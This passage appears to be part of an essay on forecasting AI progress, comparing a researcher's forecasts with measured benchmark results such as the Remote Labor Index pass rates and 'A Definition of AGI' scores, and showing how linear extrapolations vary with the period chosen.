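By 2026 he was using language models constantly. *AI #170*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes him describing them as something that sits next to him all the time and does what he tells it. In a blog post from the same year, *this time is always different*, he opposed a pause in AI development and described future AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit its culture and win conflicts with it. One reader thought he no longer believed AI was decades or centuries away, but the post gives no date. His latest specific forecast is still 2150, and it is at least three years old.

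### Fractions measured by tests

A test can measure progress by counting the tasks AI does successfully, instead of relying on a researcher's impression. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and small games. The projects took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

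In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the index's projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Much of the rise was recent, since MIT FutureTech, probably referring to the same index, wrote in April 2026 that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

In March 2025, before the index existed, Erdil wrote that there were no good tests of remote work, that AI would do very badly on one, and that a linear extrapolation might then put success decades or centuries away. The index allows that extrapolation, starting from zero in 2005, when no program could have done any of these projects. In October 2025 the progress fraction was 2.5% after twenty years, which implies 780 more years at the same rate. About a year later it was 41.3% after twenty-one years,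 which implies 30 more.

Using only the latest year gives a third answer. The pass rate rose by 38.8 of the 97.5 points that had been left, and at that pace the rest would take about nineteen months. Even with a precise measurement, the answer still depends on the period chosen.

A fixed list of projects keeps the endpoint in place, which an expert's impression may not. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from about 2023, argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. For example, engineers had to keep a car in its lane before they could discover that it would drive into wet concrete. An expert who keeps finding new difficulties may go on reporting the same fraction of progress while the pass rate on the list rises.

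The post also shows how this caution can go wrong. It said that language models were succeeding at tasks that take a few minutes and need no revision, and warned against expecting large, open-ended creative work to follow. Three years later, an agent could complete two-fifths of a set of freelance projects, many of which had taken people days.

A pass rate counts a near miss as a failure, whereas an expert would probably give it some credit. If each project had twenty steps and any mistake ruined it, an agent that got each step right 83% of the time would pass about 2.4% of the projects, and one that did so 96% of the time would pass about 44%. Someone watching the steps would already call the first agent fairly good.

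Human level may also be below 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 projects, judges would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's work. Nobody has published that comparison, but if the second freelancer passed on 60% of them, Claude Fable 5.2 would have covered about two-thirds of the distance from 2.5% to human level in a year, instead of the two-fifths it covered if human level is 100%.

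The projects also exclude work that requires a team or a conversation with the client, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. The score comes from one model, and Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. A survey of the field a few weeks earlier might therefore have reported half as much progress.

Direct forecasts also mostly underestimated recent progress, so this error is not specific to extrapolating from researchers' estimates of how far their subfields have come. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

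*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) gives a second, broader measured fraction. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which it divides into ten areas worth 10% each, such as mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%.

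GPT-5 covered 30 of the 73 points between GPT-4 and a full score, or 41%, in 29 months. Linear extrapolation puts human level three and a half years after GPT-5, in early 2029. However, weighting the ten areas equally is a choice. The areas also cover only mental abilities, so a machine could score 100% without being able to do physical tasks such as picking up a cup.

The average score implies human level in 2029, but the scores for the separate areas make that date doubtful. Mathematics rose from 4 points out of 10 to the full 10 between the two models, so it cannot raise the average any further. A full score requires the ability to store new long-term memories, which scored 0 for both models, so the same formula gives no date for it.
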